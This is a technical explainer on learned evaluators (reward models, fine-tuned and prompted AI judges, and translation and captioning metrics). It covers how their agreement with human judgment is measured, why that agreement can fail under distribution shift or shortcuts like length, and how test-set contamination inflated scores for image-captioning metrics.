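# Learned evaluators as stand-ins for human judgment, and how well they hold up when the data change

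## What learned evaluators are and how their agreement with people is measured

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or compares outputs, such as translations, summaries, school essays or chatbot replies, in place of a human judge. Developers use learned evaluators to decide which of two systems is better, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to supply the training signal for other models. The evaluator's score is a proxy for human judgment. The usual evidence that it is a good proxy is a single number that measures how closely the evaluator agrees with people on a set of test items. This number, the evaluator's measured strength, describes only that test set, and agreement may differ on other material.

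Developers replace human judges with learned evaluators to cut costs, work faster and score more outputs. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, count human annotation among the slowest and most expensive stages of building AI systems. They also point out that much of it can't be replaced by a mechanical check, such as seeing whether a program runs, because human judgment defines what counts as a good reply. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, collected human ratings of 2.3 million sentences from 4,380 translation systems at Microsoft over almost three years. Few developers could pay for that. Training a language model is even more demanding, because the model produces new outputs at every step and each needs a score immediately.

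The idea of a learned evaluator is about sixty years old. Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and reported the first results in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967). At least four teachers independently graded each of 272 high-school essays. A program then counted thirty surface features, including length, commas and average word length, and a regression weighted the counts to predict the teachers' grades. Page used "trins" (from "intrinsic") for the qualities a reader cares about, such as apt word choice, and "proxes" for countable features that correlate with them, such as the share of uncommon words. Together the proxes correlated with the grades at 0.71. A later version learned from 1,014 rated essays. Education Week (1995) gave length as an example of a prox, because raters tend to give longer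 essays higher scores. Translation researchers later applied the same approach using neural networks instead of hand-picked counts. Their older metrics, such as BLEU, compared a translation's wording with that of a human reference. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, instead trained a metric on human assessments. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fitted a reward model to human choices between summaries and then trained a language model to score well on it.

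### Four kinds of evaluator

A regression metric predicts a human rating. COMET does this from the source sentence, the system's translation and a human reference translation. A pretrained multilingual model turns each text into a vector, a small network combines the vectors into one number, and training minimizes the mean squared error between that number and the human rating. Rei and colleagues also built a variant that learns from rankings. Most of the available ratings come from the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly competition. From 2017, its annotators gave each translated segment a number from 0 to 100 (*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, 2024).

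A reward model also gives a response a single number, but it usually learns from choices between two responses rather than from ratings. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such models as cheap to run and often strong on test data that resemble their training data, but notes that their scores don't explain why one response is better than another.

The other two kinds are AI judges, which are language models that return a verdict. A fine-tuned judge has had further training on verdicts; *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists JudgeLM and Prometheus among its examples. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method. The judge takes a question and two responses and returns a verdict, often after writing out its reasoning. For training, a teacher model writes many sample judgments of pairs whose correct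 verdict the developers already know. The judge then learns to imitate the samples that reached the correct verdict and, under some training methods, to avoid those that did not.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions and no such training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use one: asking which of two answers is better, asking for a grade on a single answer, or supplying a reference solution to grade against. The human labels for the task are used only to check the judge, not to fit it, so the user can seldom say what data shaped its verdicts. The judge is still not independent of human preferences because, as Zheng and colleagues note, chat models have often already been trained on human feedback.

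### Making a reward model

Training a learned evaluator starts with collecting human judgments on pairs of outputs. Stiennon and colleagues took posts from Reddit and gathered several summaries of each, some from language models and one by the post's author. Hired labelers then picked the better of two summaries. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons, and the training set took thousands of labeler hours. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a faster procedure in which labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at once. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

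Next comes fitting the scores. The developers take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The labelers supplied only choices, so something has to connect choices to numbers. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, which Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, write as follows, with y⁺ for the response the labeler chose and y⁻ for the one the labeler rejected:

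P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training then looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) )

over the N pairs. A pair in which the chosen response leads by two points adds about 0.13 to the sum. If it trails by two points, the pair adds about 2.13, so the pressure falls mainly on pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

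The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score does not change its result. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts, so a score of 3 on one prompt may not mean the same as a score of 3 on another.

Finally, developers test the reward model on held-out pairs, which were not used in fitting. Its accuracy is how often it gives the higher score to the response that the labeler chose. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of training comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. A reward model that passes the test can then be used to train a language model, but this risks overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after the quality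 it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

### Measuring agreement

The count in that last step is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the evaluator puts in the same order as people do. Kendall's tau uses the same comparisons on a different scale. Call a pair concordant if evaluator and people order it the same way and discordant if they order it in opposite ways. In its simplest form,

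τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

Here is an invented case with five translations.

| Translation | Human rating | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.82 |
| B | 75 | 0.85 |
| C | 60 | 0.60 |
| D | 40 | 0.35 |
| E | 20 | 0.41 |

Suppose an evaluator ranks five items, A to E, and disagrees with people only on the order of A and B and the order of D and E. Five items make ten pairs, so the evaluator orders eight pairs correctly and two incorrectly. Its pairwise accuracy is 8/10 = 0.80, and its Kendall's tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Without ties, tau is always twice the accuracy minus one, so random scoring gives an accuracy of about 0.5 and a tau of about 0.

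A metric can order most pairs correctly and still have a tau that looks low. The ranking version of COMET reached taus between 0.427 and 0.693 on translations from English, which corresponds to ordering roughly 71% to 85% of pairs correctly. Those pairs were also fairly easy, because the WMT procedure dropped any pair whose human ratings differed by 25 points or less. Tau can also show what training on human judgments adds. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues, 2023) took Prism, a metric that had not been trained on human ratings, and trained it further on human judgments of news translations. This raised its tau on English-to-German news from 0.193 to 0.253.

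Human raters often give translations equal scores, which complicates measuring agreement. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that people tied 53% of the pairs in one WMT dataset. In a small example from the paper, people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and gets six pairs wrong, because it gives different scores to the four translations that people rated equal. The simple tau above skips pairs that people tied, so it is 0.78 for the first metric and a perfect 1.0 for the second. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicted ties, which is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second.

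When people only label outputs acceptable or unacceptable, the usual measure of agreement is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of acceptable outputs that score above a threshold against the share of unacceptable outputs that do, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable output scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with a tie counting as half. If people accept A and B in the table and reject the other three translations, both accepted translations outscore all the rejected ones, so AUC is 1.0, although tau on the same scores is 0.60. If people accept only A, it outscores three of the four others and AUC drops to 0.75.

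An evaluator's measured agreement with people also depends on the unit of comparison and on how hard the test pairs are. Kocmi and colleagues compared whole translation systems by their average scores, and COMET picked the better system in 83.4% of 3,344 pairs. Among the 1,717 pairs where the human ratings showed a statistically significant difference, it was right in 96.5%. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they prompted GPT-4 to act as a judge. Its agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the two chatbots being compared grew further apart in quality.

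People disagree with one another, so the natural baseline for a learned evaluator is inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which human judges agree on the same items. Excluding ties, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time and that two humans agreed 81% of the time. This does not show that GPT-4 judges better than people, because a judge that stays close to the majority view tends to agree with a random individual more often than another random individual would. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a prompted judge of argument quality matched the human majority 72% of the time, while pairs of people matched 56% of the time. These two figures are not directly comparable, because a majority vote averages out individual noise and is easier to match than a single person's judgment.

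*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a fairer comparison by leaving out each annotator in turn and checking whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as the missing person did, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. The model qualifies as a replacement if it passes against at least half of the annotators. Omar and colleagues built a related test that works when different people label different items, and applied it to 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. Success depended mainly on the dataset, which suggests that a pass on one task is not enough to justify using the model on others.

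### Source, target and the ways they differ

An evaluator's source distribution is the kind of data it learned from, and its target distribution is the kind of data people use it on. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. For a prompted judge, the closest thing to a known source is the data someone validated it on. A matched test draws its items from the source distribution, as Page did when he graded 138 essays with weights derived from 138 others in the same collection.

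In a covariate shift, the inputs change but people would judge each input as before. For example, a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts might have to score summaries of news articles by the same standard. Such a shift doesn't necessarily harm performance. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on pairs of news summaries, it agreed with labelers on 66.5% of them, while labelers agreed with each other on 66.9%.

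In a change of criterion, people judge the same input differently because the people or the instructions are different. The InstructGPT project, for example, put helpfulness first in its training labels and truthfulness first in its final evaluation. It also measured the effect of a change of people by training reward models on four groups of labelers and testing them on a fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the labelers who had supplied the training data and 69.6% on the new group. The drop is small, but both groups worked under the same project's instructions. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who labeled its training data, since success may show only that the model has fitted their habits.

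After a covariate shift, the old labels are still correct for their own items, but the evaluator lacks examples of the new kind. If the criterion changes instead, collecting more labels under the old criterion will not help, because some of those labels are wrong for the new purpose. Real cases often involve both changes. Le and colleagues point out that two datasets about helpfulness can differ at once in their prompts, response style and instructions to annotators.

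An evaluator's input has two parts, a question and a response, and Singh and colleagues treat their distributions separately. The question distribution covers subject and difficulty, and the response distribution covers the style, ability and quirks of the generators, the systems whose outputs the evaluator scores. A company that keeps its test questions and installs a newer chatbot shifts only the responses. If it opens the old chatbot to hospital staff, it shifts the questions and, in practice, the responses too, since answers depend on the questions. To separate the two effects, Singh and colleagues test judges on training questions with fresh responses and on questions absent from training. They separately vary whether the responses come from older, weaker generators or newer, stronger ones.

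## Why agreement on one distribution does not settle agreement on another

An evaluator's accuracy is an average over whatever pairs are in the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) builds this into its definition, in which a reward model has an accuracy only relative to some distribution of output pairs. The paper also warns that a benchmark figure may mislead when the prompts or outputs in actual use differ substantially from those in the benchmark. Write a(x) for the chance that the evaluator orders pair x as people do, and p(x) for how common that pair is. Then

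accuracy = Σ p(x) a(x)

Average agreement can fall on new data because pairs that the evaluator always handled badly have become more common, or because the evaluator was getting the source pairs right for a reason that doesn't hold on the target. Either can happen under a pure covariate shift, with people's judgments unchanged.

### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose an evaluator is right on 95% of easy pairs, where one answer is clearly better, and on 60% of hard ones. If 80% of the test pairs are easy, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. If only 20% are easy, it scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67%. The 88% is correct for the first mix of pairs, but it doesn't predict how the same evaluator will score on the second.

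On paper, developers can predict this drop without collecting new labels. The method is importance weighting, which counts each source pair according to how much more common its kind is in the target:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Here easy pairs get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and hard pairs a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Out of 100 source pairs, the evaluator gets 76 of the 80 easy ones right and 12 of the 20 hard ones. The weighted count of correct pairs is 76 × 0.25 + 12 × 4 = 67 out of a weighted total of 100, so the target accuracy is 67%.

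Importance weighting assumes that the correct labels are the same in both distributions. Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, include this assumption in their definition of correcting a biased sample. The method also requires everything that occurs in the target to occur in the source. If hard pairs made up 80% of the target but none of the source, their weight would be 0.8 divided by zero, and reweighting could not supply the missing information. Thin coverage is nearly as bad. If hard pairs make up 2% of a source test with 1,000 pairs, those 20 pairs determine 80% of the reweighted figure, which gives it a standard error of about nine percentage points.

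In practice, it is also hard to know which groups to weight. Sorting pairs into easy and hard gives the right answer only if the evaluator does as well on the target's hard pairs as on the source's. The overall score is little help in finding the groups that matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, notes that high accuracy on held-out preferences can coexist with systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts or for a minority of raters. If that subgroup makes up 2% of the test, an evaluator can be wrong on all of it and lose only two percentage points of accuracy.

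Which AI judge is most accurate can depend on the type of error it has to catch. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o expand correct answers into short explanations and write a flawed counterpart to each. The flaw was a fabricated fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. On 245 of the harder pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of seven prompted judges, at 89.7% against 80.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But on pairs where the flaw was a missing qualification, Sonnet scored 59.2%, 11.3 points below Haiku. Someone who mainly needs to catch such omissions would therefore do better with Haiku, despite its lower overall score.

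The seven judges' ranking by sensitivity to omissions was nearly the reverse of their ranking by sensitivity to fabricated facts (the Spearman correlation was −0.86, on a scale from −1 to 1). Li and colleagues had picked the 245 pairs because at least one of the judges got them wrong, which could distort comparisons between those judges, so they built another 139 hard pairs without looking at the judges' errors. On these, the two judges best at noticing omissions were still among the bottom three overall.

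### When the evaluator relied on a shortcut

Suppose two evaluators have the same score on the source data. The quality evaluator responds to what people care about and is right 80% of the time on any material. The length evaluator prefers the longer answer, which is the better one in 80% of pairs in the source data and 45% in the target data. Assume that the quality evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to length.

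| Pairs | Quality evaluator | Length evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Source, longer answer better (80% of pairs) | 80% | 100% |
| Source, shorter answer better (20% of pairs) | 80% | 0% |
| All source pairs | 80% | 80% |
| All target pairs | 80% | 45% |

Both evaluators score 80% on a test that matches the training distribution, even if the test is clean and has no items duplicated from the training data. A larger test would only measure those scores more precisely. But on the target distribution, the length evaluator does worse than a coin flip.

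The first two rows do separate them, so a developer who already suspects length can find the problem in the source data by checking the pairs where the shorter answer won. The shortcut can be seen as another case of a changing mix, with groups that nobody thought to define. But a developer who didn't suspect length wouldn't know to check those pairs, and if the longer answer had won every source pair, there would be none to check.

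Length is a realistic example of a shortcut. Page's essay grader used it in the 1960s, and *From Approximation to Emergence* lists it among the predictors a reward model may learn. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why a model might depend on such a shortcut. One is that the shortcut carries extra information in the source data, so the model with the best source score has to use it. For example, a skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks surgeons had made around lesions suspected to be cancerous. Retraining it on the same data would reproduce that fault.

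In other cases, many different models reach the same accuracy on the source data, some using the shortcut and some not, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified. They illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one over the duration of infection. Early case counts determine that difference but not the two quantities separately, so two versions of the model can fit the early counts equally well and predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

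D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models, similar to learned evaluators, to score how close two sentences are in meaning, using human similarity ratings. The models differed only in the random seeds used in training, and all 100 correlated with the human scores at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model scored "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some models, the difference between the two scores followed the real share of women in each profession fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.7, while in others the correlation was only 0.3. How well a model agreed with people was a poor guide to how much it relied on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.21 and a confidence interval that reached down to about zero.

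That experiment measured reliance on a stereotype, but the same paper also includes a test of accuracy from medical genomics. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, which differed only in which of several near-interchangeable genetic variants they used. The predictors performed about equally well on the mostly British population that supplied the training data. Their performance varied much more on other patients, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. Copies of a reward model that agree on source data can similarly disagree on other data, and developers can use that disagreement as a warning sign.

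Reward models can also differ in this hidden way because of a small design choice. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two types. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with an output layer for the score. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score is how much training has raised the probability of the response:

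r(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π is the trained language model, π_ref is usually the same model before training, and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues trained both types on the same mathematics data, starting from the same six language models. On the matched test the explicit models averaged 97.1% and the implicit ones 97.2%. On other mathematics problems, where the responses had a different surface form, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, barely above chance.

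Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two types of model treat wording. An explicit model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit model's score depends on the exact words, and raising the probability of one wording can lower that of a paraphrase. In a controlled test, they trained models to prefer four ways of expressing agreement over four ways of expressing disagreement. Both types ranked those wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, almost always ranking disagreement above agreement.

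Papers that propose more robust reward models report similar but smaller gaps. The model in *InfoRM* (2024) came within 0.4 points of a standard reward model on two source datasets, but scored 46.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 40.6% for the standard model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports that its method beat a rival by seven points on the shifted benchmark reWordBench, although the two had similar accuracy on the source data. Both papers test their own methods, so I would put little weight on the exact sizes of these gaps.

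### Fine-tuned judges as task-specific classifiers

For the first generation of fine-tuned AI judges, high agreement on their own test sets did not establish agreement with people on other data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters whose developers had reported results comparable to those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. JudgeLM scored 82.4% on its own test set, against 84.2% for a prompted GPT-4. Prometheus, which grades single answers, correlated with the reference grades at 0.86 on its own test, against 0.74 for GPT-4. GPT-4, not people, supplied the reference verdicts in both tests, so the figures show how well the judges had learned to copy another evaluator.

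The judges did worse outside the settings they were trained for, though not uniformly. JudgeLM did almost as well on PandaLM's test set as PandaLM itself. The largest drops came when the format changed. When Huang and colleagues asked Prometheus to choose between two answers, it was right on 24.6% of JudgeLM's test set, and grading each answer separately and comparing the grades raised this only to 54.2%. Changing the instructions also made little difference. Auto-J and Prometheus did about as well with their original prompts as with prompts asking them to look only at factual accuracy or toxicity, which suggests that rewriting the prompt may not be enough to adapt a judge to a new criterion.

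The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from LLMBar, a benchmark that includes four adversarial sets in which the wrong answer looks better superficially, for example by being longer or more fluent. The four judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these sets, and GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. Random guessing would score around 50%, so a judge scoring near 20% was systematically choosing the more polished wrong answer.

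Huang and colleagues then trained three new judges on each of the four training sets. The first generated its verdict as text, the second used the same language model with a classification layer, and the third was a classifier about twenty times smaller. On JudgeLM's test set, their verdicts matched one another with F1 scores (a measure of overlap, here out of 100) of 83 to 85, but matched GPT-4's at only 64 to 65. On Prometheus's test set, their grades correlated with one another at 0.95 to 0.98 and with GPT-4's at about 0.63. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned each judge into a "task-specific classifier" fitted to its training data, whatever its architecture.

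I think the agreement Huang and colleagues found between their three judges is compatible with underspecification, where identical training produces models that behave differently. They measured agreement on matched test sets, where underspecified models are supposed to agree. Their comparison shows that the training data largely fixed the verdicts on similar data, but it doesn't show how far the judges would have diverged on other data.

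### A bound on the target error

Learning theory has a general result connecting source and target performance. It applies to yes-or-no classifiers, and an evaluator that picks the better of two answers is one of these. Its error is one minus its accuracy. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

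plus a term for sampling noise that shrinks as the samples grow.

The divergence d measures how much the two distributions differ relative to a class of evaluators, such as every possible setting of one network's weights. Half of d is the largest gap, over all pairs of evaluators in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on source data and how often it disagrees on target data. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single evaluator in the class could achieve.

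The proof compares our evaluator with the one that achieves λ, which we call the joint best. On target data, our evaluator can be wrong only where the joint best is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½d higher than on the source, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and ½d gives the bound.

A change of criterion can raise λ. Suppose two groups of people judge the same pairs and give opposite verdicts on 30% of them. Any evaluator must be wrong for one of the groups on each of those pairs, so λ is at least 0.30. If λ is large, training on the source alone does not guarantee accuracy on the target.

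The bound is much less useful for predicting the size of the target error. If the class contains only the quality evaluator and the length evaluator, and their errors are independent, the two disagree on 32% of source pairs and 53% of target pairs, so ½d is 0.21. The quality evaluator has the lowest combined error, 0.20 on each side, so λ is 0.40. Both evaluators have a source error of 0.20, so the bound on target error is 0.20 + 0.21 + 0.40 = 0.81 for each. The true target errors are 0.20 for the quality evaluator and 0.55 for the length evaluator. The bound holds, but it guarantees only 19% accuracy and gives no reason to choose one evaluator over the other. A larger class could lower λ, but it could also raise the divergence.

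Developers can estimate a divergence of this kind without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more easily it separates them, the greater the divergence. If it separates them perfectly, the corresponding half-divergence is 1 and the bound is uninformative, because no error can exceed 100%. I suspect this is common with text, because collections of text often differ in obvious ways that have little to do with quality. Estimating λ requires human labels from the target, and with enough of those a developer could measure the evaluator's target error directly. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes λ as usually intractable to compute and as making the bound "very conservative and loose in many cases". The paper replaces λ with a direct measure of how much the labeling rules differ, which is easier to interpret but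 still depends on target labels.

### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary cases are often far more regular than a worst-case bound guarantees. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, on source data and on shifted data, and plotted one against the other on axes stretched near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. With 1,060 models trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and tested on a later reconstruction of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. For satellite photographs from later years, scored on the worst-performing region, it explained 98.4%. Accuracy usually dropped on the shifted data, but the models that were better on the source data were still better after the shift.

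If evaluators behave the same way, a test on data like their training data will misstate how well they agree with human judgment on new data, but will still rank them correctly. The ranking may be all that someone choosing between evaluators needs.

The linear relationship between accuracy on the source data and accuracy on new data does not always appear. Miller and colleagues also trained models to detect tumors in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the source data ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images. When they added simple random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation.

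They offer a simple theory of when to expect a line. In a model with two bell-shaped clouds of data points, one for each label, they prove that

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ k · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve and k depends on the shift. With k = 0.7, a source accuracy of 95% becomes about 88%, and 80% becomes about 72%. The proof assumes that the direction of the shift has nothing to do with the particular classifier. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the shift, the relationship can break down. This matters for reward models, because a language model trained to raise a reward model's score is shifting the data in a direction that depends on that reward model.

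Noisy labels can also break the positive correlation between source and target accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, so that models that do better on the source do worse on the target. The paper adds that shortcuts can have the same effect. Human preference data contain plenty of noise, since labelers often disagree, and they contain shortcuts such as length. By analogy, the positive correlation seems less likely to hold for evaluators than for image classifiers.

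Direct tests on evaluators are fewer, and their results are mixed. Some evidence suggests that rankings hold up when the data change. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models scored about 20 points lower on their new benchmark than on its predecessor, RewardBench, but that scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with how well the models did when used to pick the best of several answers on other tests. Malik and colleagues warn, though, that choosing the highest scorer does not guarantee good results when training a language model. The 20-point drop is hard to attribute to the new material, because the new benchmark mostly requires picking the best of four answers instead of the better of two. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model that wins 90% of its pairwise comparisons would pick the best of four only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

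Results for prompted judges are similar. Li and colleagues ranked their seven judges by how often each picked the right answer in both orders of presentation, and the rankings on different benchmarks had an average Spearman correlation of 0.87. Rankings by sensitivity to particular kinds of error were less consistent across benchmarks. Both studies start from benchmarks, and probably few of those are matched tests for the evaluators. The studies also rely heavily on text written by language models. *RMGAP* (2026), another reward-model benchmark that relies on such text, leaves open whether rankings would change on questions and answers written by people.

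Razin and colleagues, by contrast, found that the ranking of their two types of reward model reversed when the data changed. After training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, the explicit models led on the matched test by 75.2% to 64.6%, but the implicit models led on mathematics and code by 72.0% to 62.1%. A developer who relied on the matched test would have picked the type that was about ten points worse on mathematics and code. The implicit models also scored higher on mathematics and code than on the matched test, so accuracy does not always fall on new data. *SoliReward* (2025) reports a smaller rise for a reward model that checks generated videos for physical errors and deformities. The model scored 78.5% on held-out data from its training set and 80.1% on videos from other leading generators such as Veo 3.

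I think these results are easier to reconcile than they look, because a high correlation across many evaluators is weak evidence of how two with similar scores will rank on different data. Suppose source and target accuracy correlate at 0.95 across a large group of evaluators, and both have a standard deviation of ten points. If the scatter around the regression line is normal, an evaluator that leads another by ten points on the source will also lead on the target about 98% of the time, but one that leads by a single point will do so only about 59% of the time. Developers usually use a matched test to choose among a few strong candidates with similar scores, and for that choice it is not much better than chance.

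## How a test set can overstate an evaluator's strength

So far we have assumed that, in a matched test, the evaluator never trained on the test items and the agreement figure reflects the ability its users need. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, found problems with both assumptions in the datasets behind several image-captioning metrics. Test items from one dataset were in the training data of another, and most of the reported agreement came from spotting captions that were plainly wrong.

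An image-captioning metric scores a short description of a picture. Polos, DENEB and Pearl are regression metrics like COMET, but the features they take from pretrained networks describe the image as well as the text. Each came with its own collection of human judgments: Polaris for Polos, Nebula for DENEB and Spica for Pearl. Rigel, a fine-tuned AI judge, was also trained on Spica. In *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*, Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025) report that Spica contains 333,397 judgments from 2,360 annotators and that Pearl beat earlier metrics on five benchmarks, among those that work without a large language model.

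### Test items in the training data

Polaris, Nebula and Spica share images, but the overlap can't be identified from file names, so Zhang and colleagues compared the content itself. They counted two images as the same if their decoded pixels were identical, and two captions as the same if their text was identical. By this rule, the Spica training set contains 17,856 of the 26,122 samples in the Polaris test set (68.4%), and the Nebula training set contains 50.2% of them. The Polaris training set contains 43.3% of Spica's test samples and 24.4% of Nebula's. Using a looser rule that also matches re-saved photographs and near-identical captions raises these shares by less than a percentage point.

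Of the captions that Polaris's test set shares with Spica's training set, 96.7% have exactly the same average human rating in both. The training data for a metric trained on Spica therefore include the ratings it should predict for most of the Polaris test set.

A sample in Polaris or Spica is one person's rating, so a caption with eight ratings counts eight times. The overlap between Spica's training set and Polaris's test set is 68.4% by sample but only 32% by caption, because the shared captions are the ones with several ratings each. The 68.4% figure is more relevant because metric papers compute their correlations over samples.

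A developer who checked only their own collection would have found little overlap between its training and test sets. The overlap is 2.2% for Spica and zero for the other two. EXPERT is another metric, and its developers noticed that Polaris and Nebula share captioned images and merged the two for training. They did not check whether any shared items were in one collection's training set and the other's test set.

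### Measuring the inflation

If the metric scored lower after being retrained without the duplicates in its training set, that would be weak evidence of memorization. Removing them shrinks Pearl's training data by 42,493 samples, or 13.7%, and a model trained on less data may do worse for other reasons.

Zhang and colleagues instead looked at where in the test set the score fell. They divided the Polaris test samples into those that Spica's training set duplicates, those where it has only the image with other captions, and those whose image it lacks entirely. A general loss of quality should lower the score on every group, while a loss of memorized answers should lower it only on the duplicates. With Δ for the advantage of the model trained on the released data over the model trained without duplicates, the inflation is

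I = Δ(duplicated) − Δ(unseen image)

Zhang and colleagues also trained a control, for which they kept all the duplicates and removed as many other samples as they had removed in deduplication. They chose samples that resembled the deleted duplicates in their number of ratings and range of scores. If the fall came from having less data of that kind, the control's score should fall too. They trained each version three times with different random seeds and scored it with Kendall's tau multiplied by 100, so a "point" is 0.01 of tau.

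On the whole Polaris test set, Pearl scored 61.32 with the released training data and 57.61 without the duplicates. The groups show where the difference arose:

| Polaris test samples | Released data, lead over deduplicated | Matched control, lead over deduplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | +6.45 | +7.37 |
| Unseen image | +1.20 | +0.18 |
| Gain specific to duplicates | +5.24 | +7.19 |

The 95% interval for the 5.24 runs from 4.08 to 6.42. The amount of training data can't explain the advantage, because the control had a smaller training set yet kept the whole advantage on the duplicates and had almost none on unseen images. Deduplication does lower scores in general by about a point, including on Composite, an older benchmark that shares only one sample with Spica. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted that drop as inflation.

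Pearl gained just 0.07 points on the middle group, which has a shared image but a different caption. That figure is a poor measure of the effect of sharing an image, because 84% of these samples have the lowest possible rating, so most pairs tie and the rest are easy for any model. Among the 958 samples above the lowest rating, the gain was 2.6 points, close to the 2.2 on comparable samples with unseen images. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that shared images alone inflate the score, but the test is too small to rule out an effect of a few points.

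Memorization should also increase with more passes over the training data, and it did. After one pass, the versions of Pearl trained with the duplicates led the deduplicated version on those samples by 2.5 points. After five passes they led by 10.4 points, while all versions stayed within half a point of each other on the other test samples. The 10.4-point gap comes from only one training run on each side, because most runs had stopped by then. After three passes, when all but one of the runs were still going, the gap was already about 7 points.

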